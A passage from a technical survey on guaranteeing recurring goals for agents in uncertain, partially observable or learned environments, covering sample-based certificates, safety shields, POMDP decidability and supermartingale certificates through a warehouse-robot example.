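Akshay and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. They computed a certificate for each of seven models, changed the model's probabilities slightly, and checked whether the certificate still held.

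| Model | η | B | Guaranteed decrease, 1 − Bη | Actual smallest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward steps rare (0.01) | 0.017 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| Cycle, one rare forward step | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cycle, forward steps 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Five positions without cycles | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 3×3 grid | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Chain of six positions | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
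| 100 positions, one rare step | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

All seven certificates remained valid, although the theorem covers only four of them. The other three models have rare transitions, which make B large. Because the researchers perturbed known models and drew no samples, the experiments do not show how many samples a learner would need.

In theory, that number can be enormous. To be sure in advance that the estimated model is good enough, the learner needs an error below (p_min/2)ᴰ/D, where D is the length of the shortest path to the target from the farthest position. With p_min = 0.1 and D = 10, this is about 10⁻¹⁴. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence on D is necessary.

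If the learner can try the policy's action at every position directly, ranks can depend on the map alone. Positions one step from the target get rank 1, and each further step adds p_min/2 times as much as the step before. For p_min = 0.01, the ranks at one, two and three steps are 1, 1.005 and 1.005025. From every position, the policy has at least a 1 percent chance of getting one step closer, and the fall in rank from that step outweighs the worst possible setback. To compute these ranks, the learner only has to see a path to the target from every position. With 100 positions and an error probability of 0.001, this takes at most 1,146 tries at each position. If the learner can start only from the initial position, reaching a remote one may take exponentially many steps.

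Unseen transitions can't invalidate this certificate as long as they lead to positions on the map, since each of those has its own path to the target. The certificate can fail if a transition leads to a position with no way back, such as T, or to one that isn't on the map.

### Shields built from sampled data

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also starts from transitions recorded during earlier operation or in a simulator. The engineer has to learn sets of possible transition probabilities only for the part of the environment that matters for safety.

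The shield keeps the worst-case risk of a violation below the chosen limit by giving the agent a risk budget. Before each move, the agent must state how much risk to reserve for each possible next position. The shield permits the move if the average of these amounts, under the worst probabilities in the sets, does not exceed the current budget. Suppose the budget is 5 percent and a move leads to one of two rooms. If the agent reaches the left room with probability at most ½, it may reserve 10 percent for that room and nothing for the right one.

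Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for all probabilities in the sets. This seems to conflict with *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), which proves that, even in a known MDP, no shield can both guarantee a limit on the risk and leave every safe policy unchanged.

In their example, the agent reaches one of two positions, each with probability ½, and each position offers a safe action and one that always causes a violation. If the probability of a violation is limited to 50 percent, a policy may take the dangerous action in one position but not in both. A shield that observes only the position that occurred cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other. The robust shield avoids this problem by requiring the agent to divide its risk budget between the two positions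 before one is selected at random.

The robust shield covers only safety, and sets of probabilities alone are not enough for a recurring goal. After many drives from D to A that never end at T, the probability of ending up at T might still lie anywhere between 0 and 0.0001. If the set allows 0.0001 on every circuit, the worst-case probability of returning forever is zero, and the same is true for any smaller upper bound above zero. The engineer must therefore rule out the transition, either with a reliable map or with p_min.

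### Where p_min could come from

Researchers who rely on p_min usually regard it as a modest assumption. Ashok and colleagues call it "relatively light" in many realistic settings, and Agarwal and colleagues agree, comparing the assumption with having to know every transition. Akshay and colleagues call it "mild" because it restricts only transitions that exist, without specifying which transitions those are.

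In some systems, the bound is easy to find. Ashok and colleagues mention chemical reactions, where scientists typically know limits on the reaction rates. They also mention models written in the language of PRISM, a widely used verification tool, where a program can find the bound without constructing the whole arena. The bound is also easy to find for a communication protocol that waits for a random time, because its designer chose the probabilities.

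For a physical environment, the assumption is very strong, because it covers every event that can happen, including those that nobody has seen or thought of. In the warehouse, someone would have to know that no drain cover, spilled liquid or software fault can stop the robot with a nonzero probability below p_min. Data cannot establish this, because the rarest event on record gives only an upper bound on p_min, and an even rarer one may be missing. Yang and colleagues observe that transition probabilities are unknown in practice, and they treat a declared minimum as one of several ways to restrict the problem so that a guarantee becomes possible.

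The value of p_min also depends on how the engineer models the system. An aisle that clears with probability 0.01 per second clears with probability about 0.001 per tenth of a second, so a finer time step lowers p_min and raises the number of samples, although the total test time stays about the same. For a fault that occurs once in a billion moves, the formula gives 6.9 billion tries of each action at an error probability of 0.001.

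An engineer who cannot justify any value of p_min can still bound the risk over a limited period. If a robot is to complete 10,000 circuits with a risk of at most 1 percent from unseen transitions, their total probability must be at most one in a million per circuit. Showing this with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 6.9 million test circuits with no new transitions, roughly 690 times as many circuits as the mission.

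## When the agent cannot see the whole state

In the previous sections, the agent always knew its exact position. But a real robot may pass two places that look the same to its camera. It then has to choose its moves based on what it has seen and done, and several positions may fit that history. These positions form the agent's belief set, or belief support.

### Two positions that look alike

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera shows both A and B as "aisle". The robot can still use the map to narrow down its position. After each command, it lists every position the command could have led to from any position in its old belief set, and keeps those that match what the camera now shows.

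| Moment | Camera shows | Belief set if the forklift cannot park at A | Belief set if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival from D | aisle | {A} | {A} |
| One move later | aisle | {B} | {A, B} |
| After further waiting | aisle | {B} | {A, B} |
| On return | depot | {D} | {D} |

The robot's strategy must now give the same command whenever the past observations and commands are the same. This restriction does no harm at first. The forklift decides what happens at A, so a command to drive to D has no effect there, and at B it is the right command. A robot that always gives this command in the aisle keeps returning as long as every blockage ends.

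The hidden position matters if a wrong command does harm. Suppose that if the robot tries to drive on at A, it hits the forklift and ends up at T. The robot should then wait at A and drive at B. If the forklift cannot park, the robot can do this with one bit of memory, by waiting for one move and then driving. It needs that bit because without memory it either always drives and hits the forklift, or always waits and may stay at B forever. Tossing a coin at each move doesn't help, because the robot then risks a collision on every circuit.

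If the forklift can park, even unlimited memory does not give the robot a sure guarantee. When its belief set is {A, B}, the robot cannot tell whether it is at A, where driving is disastrous, or at B, where waiting achieves nothing. However many moves it waits before driving, the forklift may stay one move longer. Assuming that every blockage ends restored the guarantee for a robot that sees its position, but it does not help here.

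### Games with hidden positions

A computer can turn a game with hidden positions into an ordinary one by using belief sets as the positions of a new arena. The agent chooses a command, the environment chooses one of the observations that could follow, and the token moves to the updated belief set. If the agent can see when it reaches its goal, the classical algorithm finds the belief sets from which it is sure to keep reaching that goal. If the agent cannot see this, plays that look the same to it may reach the goal at different times, and the construction must also track those differences.

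The new arena can be exponentially larger. The warehouse has only seven possible belief sets because only A and B look alike, but 40 positions that all look alike have about a trillion. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) presents a method that stores only the largest winning belief sets, since a strategy that wins from one set also wins from every smaller set inside it. This often saves memory, but the worst case remains exponential.

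According to the same paper, deterministic strategies are sometimes insufficient in these games. For example, if the forklift blocks one of two doors and the robot cannot see which, the robot may have to choose at random, as in the parallel aisles.

### When chance moves the forklift

If transitions are random rather than chosen by an adversary, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Suppose the aisle at A clears with probability 0.1 per step and then leads to B or D with equal probability. The robot still cannot tell A from B, and driving at A still wrecks it.

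If the robot waits k steps in the aisle before driving, it is still at A with probability 0.9ᵏ. With k = 50, the risk of being wrecked is about 0.5 percent per circuit, so half of such robots are wrecked within 135 circuits. If the robot instead waits 50 steps on the first circuit, 57 on the second, 64 on the third and so on, the risks add up to less than 1 percent, so it keeps returning forever with probability above 0.99. Starting with a longer wait can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1. The probability cannot reach 1, because the first attempt to drive always carries some risk, and a robot that never drives eventually gets stuck at B.

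### Why probability 1 is the easier question

*On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2008) proves that an algorithm can decide whether an agent in a POMDP can meet a recurring goal with probability 1. The proof first reduces the question to whether the agent can reach a target once with probability 1. It adds a final position and makes each move out of a goal position jump there with probability ½. An agent that would keep visiting the goal forever therefore makes the jump with probability 1, while an agent that might stop visiting the goal might never jump.

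The second step tracks belief sets, which takes exponential time. A belief set is winning if a single strategy succeeds with probability 1 from every position in it, so the exact probabilities of those positions don't matter.

Checking that a goal position keeps appearing in the belief set does not guarantee that the agent keeps reaching the goal. Suppose a robot on its charger slips off with probability ½ at each step, without noticing, and can never get back on. Its belief set stays {on, off}, which contains the goal, but the robot soon leaves the charger for good. The added jump reveals this failure, because a robot that has slipped off can no longer reach the final position.

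### Why positive probability is undecidable

Baier and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for all POMDPs, whether the agent can meet its recurring goal with any probability above zero. This is because the answer can depend on exact probabilities over an endless series of attempts.

The hidden aisle shows this dependence. If λ is the probability that the aisle stays blocked for another step, and the robot waits kᵢ steps on circuit i, it keeps returning forever with probability

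(1 − λ^k₁) · (1 − λ^k₂) · (1 − λ^k₃) · …

Suppose the robot waits one step on each of the first 2 circuits, two steps on each of the next 4, three on each of the next 8, and so on. Baier and colleagues show that it then has a positive probability of returning forever exactly when λ is below ½. That probability is about 1.4 percent for λ = 0.4 and zero for λ = 0.6, although the same transitions are possible in both cases.

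The undecidability proof replaces each wait with an attempt to operate a machine whose state the agent cannot see. The agent feeds the machine a sequence of commands, and the machine accepts the sequence with some probability. For some small ε, either the machine accepts at least one sequence with probability above 1 − ε, or it accepts every sequence with probability at most ε. Madani, Hanks and Condon had already proved that no algorithm can always determine which.

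The agent makes its attempts in rounds, and two conditions apply:

- Every round must contain at least one accepted attempt.
- The rounds must be so short that an agent whose attempts each succeed with probability only ε would be certain to fail in some round.

If the machine accepts every sequence with probability at most ε, no schedule satisfies both conditions. If it accepts some sequence with probability above 1 − ε, the schedule from the aisle satisfies both. The agent can therefore succeed with positive probability exactly when such a sequence exists. No algorithm can decide whether one exists, so no algorithm can decide whether the agent can succeed with positive probability.

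### Limiting the agent's memory

More questions become decidable if we consider only strategies with finite memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) shows that a computer can then decide, in exponential time, whether the agent can meet a given parity objective with probability 1 or with positive probability.

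But restricting the robot to finite memory can change the answer. In the hidden aisle, a robot with unlimited memory can keep returning forever with probability above 0.99. With finite memory, that probability is zero because the robot cannot keep increasing its waits. A finite-memory robot can still be useful, since a 64-bit counter would hold the growing waits for longer than any robot will last.

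Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) note in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that an agent may need memory exponential in the number of positions just to reach a target once with probability 1. In one of their examples, a small maze has three corridors that look alike. Going south leads to the target in the middle corridor and to traps in the outer two. An agent that starts in an outer corridor has to go north first and south later, so it must remember which part of the route it has completed.

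Many problems need much less memory. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) therefore searches directly for small strategies with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If this search fails, a larger strategy may still exist.

### States that become known from time to time

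Another approach is to require that the agent sometimes learns its exact position. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) define two versions in *Revelations*. A POMDP is *weakly revealing* if the agent learns its position infinitely often with probability 1, whatever it does. It is *strongly revealing* if every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new position with certainty.

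Suppose the warehouse has beacons that identify the robot's position with probability 0.01 at each step. The robot can wait until a beacon confirms that it is at B, and then drive. It never hits the forklift, and it returns infinitely often with probability 1. This strategy needs only finite memory, but once the robot is at B, it waits 100 steps on average for a signal. The signal must never be wrong, so a camera that is usually right is not enough.

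*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) extends the results for strongly revealing POMDPs to success probabilities below 1. It shows that the agent's highest probability of success equals its highest probability of reaching a position that it can identify and from which it can succeed with probability 1.

| Question | Any POMDP | Strongly revealing POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent meet a recurring goal with probability 1? | exponential time | exponential time |
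| Can it do so with positive probability? | undecidable | exponential time |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to probability 1? | undecidable | same answer as for probability 1 |
| What is its best probability, approximately? | undecidable | exponential time |
| Can it stay out of the main aisle from some moment on, with probability 1? | undecidable | exponential time |

How often the agent can return to its goal is also computable, because the frequency of visits is a long-run average reward. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the best such average is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

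Weak revelation helps less. A recurring goal is still decidable, but Belly and colleagues prove that some parity objectives are not. In one example, the agent must succeed infinitely often and make only finitely many mistakes. Each additional favourable signal it waits for halves the risk of a mistake, so in round n it waits for n in a row. This strategy succeeds with probability 1, but no strategy with finite memory does. Revelations can also be very rare. A weakly revealing POMDP with 12 positions may need 1,023 steps before the first one is possible.

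An engineer can use strong revelation as a test even if the real system lacks it. Belly and colleagues add a small chance of revelation to every transition and solve the modified POMDP. If the agent can't succeed with probability 1 in the modified POMDP, it can't in the original either. Success in the modified POMDP doesn't guarantee success in the original, since the robot succeeds with beacons but not without them.

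They also compared their exact algorithm with three deep reinforcement learning methods on a task in which an agent listens to find out which of two doors hides a tiger. The learned policies did worse in 500 simulations of 500 steps each. However, the methods had only 10,000 training steps and default settings, so this is weak evidence about what learning can achieve.

Neither kind of revelation makes all games with an adversary decidable. Belly and colleagues prove that, even with strong revelation, no algorithm can decide whether an agent can ensure with probability 1 that it eventually stays out of a region for good. They cite an earlier result that parity games become decidable if a revelation is certain within a bounded number of steps.

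*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which, once an agent knows its exact state, it never loses track of it. One example is a robot that sees its position but does not know which of several buildings it is in. The paper's algorithm approximates the highest probability of reaching a target once, but does not cover recurring goals. The hidden aisle is not one of these systems, because a robot that knows it is at A may lose track of its state after one step.

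### Shields that track belief sets

A shield for a POMDP updates the belief set after every observation and allows a command only if every belief set that could result is still winning. Junges and colleagues compute such shields for tasks in which the agent must reach a target with probability 1 and never enter a bad position. Their method builds up winning belief sets from simple strategies found by a solver. It may miss some winning sets, but it handles POMDPs with billions of belief sets.

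The shield needs a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. If the shield only has to prevent accidents, the list can safely include transitions that do not exist. The list must be exact if the shield also has to keep the target reachable, because a nonexistent transition could look like a route to the target.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested these shields with five deep reinforcement learning methods on six grid tasks, such as evading a faster robot. The table gives the average number of episodes with a safety violation for one of the methods, REINFORCE, which trained for 5,000 episodes.

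| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly switched off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually switched off | 27 | 5 |

The shield also sped up learning on several tasks, because the agent no longer spent most episodes crashing. But Carr and colleagues write that a shield "cannot force an agent to visit reach states". In the evasion task, a shielded agent that chose randomly among the allowed actions reached the exit in only 8 percent of episodes, compared with about 1 percent without a shield. They prove that the agent reaches its target with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action, but the proof gives no upper bound on how many steps this takes.

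Later shields extend the method to other settings:

- *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) adds shields to a planner that simulates possible futures before each move. By dividing the model into parts, it handles millions of positions with little effect on planning time.
- *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) recomputes the winning belief sets at each step from the predicted paths of other moving agents.
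- *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) prevents collisions between several robots with limited views. With three robots and dense obstacles, the shield sometimes found no safe combination of moves.
- *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) allows an action if a shield with perfect vision would allow it with at least a chosen probability, under every belief that fits the data. If that probability is 0.99, the remaining risk can recur at every step.

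None of these shields enforces a recurring goal. The first two enforce at most a single visit to a target, and the other three enforce only safety. The theory would, however, let an engineer compute the belief sets from which the agent can keep returning to its goal forever with probability 1, and build a budget shield on them if the agent can see when it reaches the goal. The agent would then return infinitely often with probability 1, but with no fixed limit on the time between visits.

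The closest existing work is the planner in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026). The paper computes belief sets from which one strategy meets a temporal-logic objective with probability 1, and rewards the planner for reaching them. Once the agent is in such a set, it can switch to the verified strategy. If only part of the belief set is winning, the probability that the agent is in that part is a lower bound on its chance of success.

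This bound can be far too low. In the hidden aisle without beacons, no belief set allows the robot to keep returning forever with probability 1, so the method gives a bound of zero. Yet a robot that keeps making its waits longer succeeds with probability above 0.99.

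## When the environment is a learned system

The agent may plan with a learned model of its surroundings, or the other party may be a trained system, such as a forklift driven by a neural network. A learned model may be wrong about what can happen, and a trained forklift may change its behaviour after the engineer finishes the proof.

### What a model must get right

A proof about a model carries over to the real warehouse if the two are related by what computer scientists call alternating simulation. This relation pairs real positions with model positions, beginning with the starting position, and every pair must meet three conditions:

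- If the model position is a goal, the real position is one too.
- The robot can really give every command that the model offers.
- For every real outcome of such a command, the model lists an outcome that forms another pair with it.

A sure winning strategy for the model then also wins in reality if the robot can see its real position. The robot keeps track of a matching model position and gives the command that the strategy chooses there. The second condition ensures that it can give this command, and the third ensures that it can find a matching position for whatever happens next. The tracked model positions therefore form a play that the strategy allows, which visits the goal infinitely often. The real play visits the goal at the same moments because of the first condition.

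A model can be wrong in four ways, and only two of them can produce a false guarantee.

| Error in the model | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| omits a move of the environment | false guarantee |
| adds a move of the environment | misses a valid guarantee |
| omits a move of the agent | misses a valid guarantee |
| adds a move of the agent | false guarantee |

An engineer who is unsure which moves are possible should therefore overestimate the environment's moves and underestimate the agent's. But for a recurring goal, adding a single unnecessary environment move can be enough to destroy the guarantee.

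### Loops that exist only in the model

A robot's location is continuous, so a model with finitely many positions must treat many locations as one. Suppose the model divides a 10-metre aisle into 1-metre cells, and each forward command moves the robot between 0.4 and 0.6 metres. After one command, a robot that started at the near end of a cell is still in that cell, while a robot that started at the far end has left it. The model must include both outcomes, so it contains a move from the cell back to itself. An adversary can choose this move forever, so the solver reports that the robot may never get through the aisle. In reality, the robot leaves every cell after at most three commands, because three commands move it at least 1.2 metres.

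This false loop does no harm in a safety game, because a robot that stays in a safe cell is safe. An abstraction that works well for safety can therefore fail completely for a recurring goal. Adding probabilities does not solve the problem, because the chance of staying in the cell is 1 at the near end and 0 at the far end. The model can therefore only give the range from 0 to 1, which includes the worst case where the chance is 1 every time.

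Smaller cells remove the loop. If they are 0.3 metres long, every forward command takes the robot out of its cell. But a 10-by-10-metre floor then has 1,156 cells instead of 100, and heading and speed multiply the number further. The designer can also keep the large cells and add a recurring assumption that if the robot keeps driving forward, it eventually leaves its cell. This assumption has the same form as the one that every blockage ends, but the designer can prove this one with simple arithmetic.

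### From measurements to a strategy

When engineers do not know exactly how a robot moves, they can learn its motion from measurements. *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction* (Jiang, Zhao and Coogan, 2022) does this with Gaussian-process regression, which fits a curve to the measurements and estimates how far off the curve may be at each point.

1. The robot takes measurements, and the regression gives an estimate of the unknown part of its motion, with an error bound that holds with high confidence.
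2. The software divides the floor into cells. For each command, it computes the lowest and highest probability of moving from one cell to another. The result is an interval MDP, a robust MDP in which each transition probability has its own lower and upper limit.
3. The software combines the interval MDP with an automaton that tracks progress on the task.
4. If the bounds on the chance of success are too wide, the robot follows a path that avoids forbidden cells and promises informative measurements. The software then repeats the earlier steps.
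5. Finally, the software computes a strategy for the combined model.

For example, suppose the regression predicts that a forward command moves the robot 0.9 metres, with an error of at most 0.1 metres. Uniform random noise adds between −0.05 and 0.05 metres to the distance moved. A robot that starts between 0 and 0.5 metres then ends up between 0.75 and 1.55 metres.

| Next cell | Probability |
|---|---|
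| 0.5 to 1 metre | between 0 and 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 metres | between 0 and 1 |
| 1.5 to 2 metres | between 0 and 0.5 |
| any other | exactly 0 |

For a recurring goal, the last row is the most valuable because it rules out some transitions entirely. Counting outcomes could not do this without p_min. Here, the limit on the noise and the error bound together rule them out. The error bound assumes that the motion varies smoothly between measured points, and a loose drain cover between two points would violate that assumption. If the assumption holds, the confidence level applies once to the whole curve, so the risk that the bound is wrong does not grow with each circuit.

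Many models use Gaussian noise instead, which has no upper limit. At every step, the noise can then push the robot into a wall 20 standard deviations away, with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹. That risk is negligible in practice, but if hitting the wall disables the robot, the chance that it keeps returning to its goal forever is zero. An engineer who wants to guarantee that it keeps returning has to justify a limit on the noise.

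*Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) shows that a carefully constructed interval MDP gives lower and upper bounds on the true probability of meeting the specification. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (2023) combines Gaussian process regression with a neural network. It also uses an interval MDP, because predicting several steps ahead is intractable even for ordinary Gaussian processes.

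Most of this work concerns tasks that an agent can complete in a finite number of steps, including the mobile robot task on which Jiang and colleagues tested their method. According to *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), the errors of most abstraction methods grow with the number of steps, which limits these methods to finite periods. An error of 0.001 per step could make the result meaningless after 1,000 steps. An interval MDP avoids this by including the uncertainty in each transition, so a solver can in principle analyse endless plays. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) cites work by Coogan on abstractions for omega-regular objectives, which include recurring goals.

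Model size remains a problem. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems* reports solving models with hundreds of millions of transitions, but dividing each dimension of a six-dimensional continuous drone model into 100 parts produces a trillion cells. In *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023) name scale and nonlinear motion as the two main challenges for their framework.

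### Certificates without a grid

A supermartingale certificate can prove a recurring goal without dividing the floor into cells, so it also avoids false loops. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, introduced such certificates for all omega-regular objectives that hold with probability 1. The basic requirement has the form "if the play visits X infinitely often, it also visits the goal infinitely often". To prove it, an engineer needs a function V that is never negative and meets three conditions:

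- At positions in X that are not goals, V falls on average by at least some fixed ε > 0.
- At other positions that are not goals, V does not rise on average.
- At goal positions, V may rise on average by at most some fixed M.

If V falls infinitely often, it must also rise infinitely often, and it can rise on average only at the goal. For an ordinary recurring goal, X contains all positions.

In the blocked corridor, the robot had to return if the forklift left A free infinitely often, so X contains every position except A. For a robot that stays among D, A and B, V can be 0 at D and 1 at A and B. V falls from 1 to 0 when the robot drives from B to D, and it never rises at A, whether the forklift stays or moves on. This certificate works whatever the probability that the forklift clears the aisle, even if it is zero.

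The same method works on infinite arenas. Abate and colleagues give the example of a process that counts upwards and must visit even numbers infinitely often. V is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones, so the certificate needs only two values for infinitely many positions.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to success probabilities below 1. Its example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a random number, uniform between −2 and 1, so the walk moves down 0.5 on average. If the walk exceeds 100, it stops there forever. The goal is to be at or below 0 infinitely often.

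Their certificate has a safety function and a liveness function. The safety function is

S(x) = −9 + (5/16)x.

It is at most −8 at the start and falls by 5/32 per step on average, and its possible changes in one step lie within an interval of length 1. A known theorem then limits the probability that S ever reaches zero, which happens at x = 28.8, to

exp(−8 · 8 · 5/32) = e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

Above 0, the liveness function falls by 3/8 per step on average, so a walk that stays in the safe region keeps meeting its goal. The walk therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.9999. The software writes both functions as formulas with unknown coefficients, and a solver chooses values that meet all the conditions. This took 27 seconds on a laptop, and 5 seconds in a second version where the software also had to find a controller.

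However, this recurring goal is easy because the walk keeps drifting down, so it eventually stays below 0 for good unless it gets stuck above 100. The safety function must also fall on average at every step while it is negative. If a warehouse robot follows an endless circuit inside a building, a polynomial such as S has a lowest value there and cannot keep falling forever. The certificate therefore suits systems that drift ever further from danger, but not this robot. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate may not exist even when a controller meets the specification.

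*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) closes part of this gap with certificates that exist whenever a system meets an omega-regular objective with probability 1, provided that its positions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One example is a casino that lends money without limit. The gambler bets on a fair coin while solvent and on an unfavourable one while in debt. If the unfavourable coin wins with probability 0.45, a gambler who owes one dollar becomes solvent again with probability 0.82. But each return to solvency leads to new debt with probability 1, so the gambler eventually stays in debt forever.

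A complete theory guarantees that a certificate exists, but someone still has to find it. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, propose using reinforcement learning. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each goal position, and its value function V gives the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If the policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and the average time to reach it is bounded, then

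W = 1/(1 − γ) − V

is a certificate. Suppose the forklift cannot park and leads the robot from A to B or D with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, W is about 5.7 at D, 6.1 at B and 6.3 at A, and it falls by about 0.4 on average with each step outside D.

They confirmed the result on a small grid world, where they computed V exactly. A neural network only estimates V, and the estimate may not be accurate enough. If the agent needs up to 100 steps on average to reach the goal and γ is 0.99, their theorem guarantees a fall in W of only 0.0037 per step. V can be as large as 100, yet errors of only 0.002 at neighbouring positions could hide that fall.

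All these certificates assume that the engineer knows how the system moves. They can still hold if a learned model is somewhat wrong, as long as the function falls by a large enough margin. In the random walk, the true average step could be −0.25 instead of −0.5, with the same spread, and the same functions would still prove success with probability above 0.99. If the true average step were 0 or higher, the proof would fail.

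### Shields on learned models

Shields also need a model. In the July lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) called the availability of an accurate world model the method's central assumption.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes how to build a shield without a prior model of the environment. While the agent trains, a program records its actions, the environment's moves and the results. The program arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, then merges positions that behaved alike to form a finite automaton. The shield blocks actions that lead to a violation in this automaton, and the program regularly updates the automaton and the shield.

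Merging lets the shield block dangerous actions that the agent has not yet experienced. If two stretches of wall look alike in the records, a crash into one may lead the shield to block both. But merging too early can make safe actions look dangerous, so Waga and colleagues merge two positions only if they share a long enough sequence of moves and results. The shield also treats untried actions as safe, because otherwise the agent could not explore.

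The shield provably prevents every violation if the learned automaton contains every sequence of moves that the real system allows, with the same result in both. This requires the system to be deterministic once both players have chosen their moves. If the agent keeps exploring all the actions the shield allows, in long enough training runs, the automaton eventually meets the condition for those actions, but the agent has no guarantee until then.

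Waga and colleagues tested the shield on seven tasks, with 30 training runs per method and task. In a car-racing game, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77 percent. In a grid world with another robot that moved at random, the average number of such episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final controllers were safe in 73 percent of episodes, compared with 80 percent without the shield. They say the shield probably blocked useful exploration there. These results support using the shield to reduce accidents during training, but not to certify a robot.

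A shield for a recurring goal would have to be stricter about untried actions. It might allow the agent to try one, but it could not treat that action as a route to the depot.

Agents that learn from camera images often use a latent world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how they will change. A shield can simulate possible futures in this model and block an action if too many of them end badly. This can prevent accidents, but it proves nothing about the real environment without a bound on the model's error. High average accuracy does not provide this bound. If the drive from D to A ends in the drain cover once in 10,000 times, a model that never predicts this is right 99.99 percent of the time, yet the robot will eventually get stuck. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy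 alone does not establish safety.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction together, with a measurable error between them. The paper cites early results that make this look feasible, but it presents a research programme, not a finished method.

An engineer can also limit what the shield needs to know. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that protects a robot in a building it has no map of. The shield relies only on the robot's distance sensors and on known, deterministic rules for how the robot moves. Before deployment, a program proves that the shield will always find a safe action. The shield can also forbid the robot from returning to the same region within a set number of steps. This discourages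 driving in circles but does not guarantee that the robot reaches its destination.

### An opponent that keeps learning

Suppose the forklift's driver is a neural network that adjusts its behaviour after every encounter with the robot. A sure winning strategy still works here, because the network's behaviour depends on what has happened so far, and the proof covers every history-dependent forklift strategy. The guarantee also holds if the network uses random numbers or is given the robot's strategy in advance, because every play that the arena allows under that strategy meets the goal. If the forklift cannot park at A, even a network trained to delay the robot cannot make a circuit take more than three moves.

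The guarantee holds only if the arena includes every move the learner can make. A network rewarded for blocking the robot may learn to block the aisle by parking across it or pushing a pallet into it, even if no human driver ever did. An engineer should therefore list the moves the forklift can physically make rather than those drivers have made.

Guarantees that depend on the forklift's probabilities are much less robust. Suppose the aisle at A cleared with probability 0.1 per step during testing, but the network then learns that blocking increases its reward. The table shows three ways the probability of clearing might change during one blockage.

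| Probability of clearing at each step | Does the blockage end? | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| always 0.1 | with probability 1 | 10 steps |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | with probability 1 | infinite |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | with probability ½ | infinite |

The same transitions remain possible in all three rows, so knowing which transitions are possible is not enough. In the last two rows, the probabilities fall towards zero, so they eventually drop below p_min, however small the engineer sets it. The last row can also violate the assumption that every blockage ends. The engineer can't detect any of this from samples taken before the change, because a PAC guarantee applies to the environment that produced the samples.

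If the same company operates both machines, it can restore the guarantee by limiting the forklift. An outer layer of software could make the forklift clear the aisle with probability at least 0.01 at every step, whatever the network has learned. The robot would then return infinitely often with probability 1. Giving the forklift its own shield, which makes it move on after k steps, is better because it gives the robot a sure guarantee with a deadline.

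It is safer to rely on probabilities that the robot controls. In the parallel aisles, the robot's coin toss works against any learner that cannot predict it, so a simple random-number generator with a guessable starting value may not be good enough.

Reinforcement learning can also search for a strategy against such an opponent, once the recurring goal is turned into a reward. One way is to give each goal visit a small probability, say 0.01, of ending the training run as a success. Against the best forklift strategy, the warehouse robot then succeeds with probability 1 from D, A and B, 0.01 from E, where it gets only one visit, and 0 from C and T. The robot learns to increase this probability, while a second learner controls the forklift and learns to reduce it.

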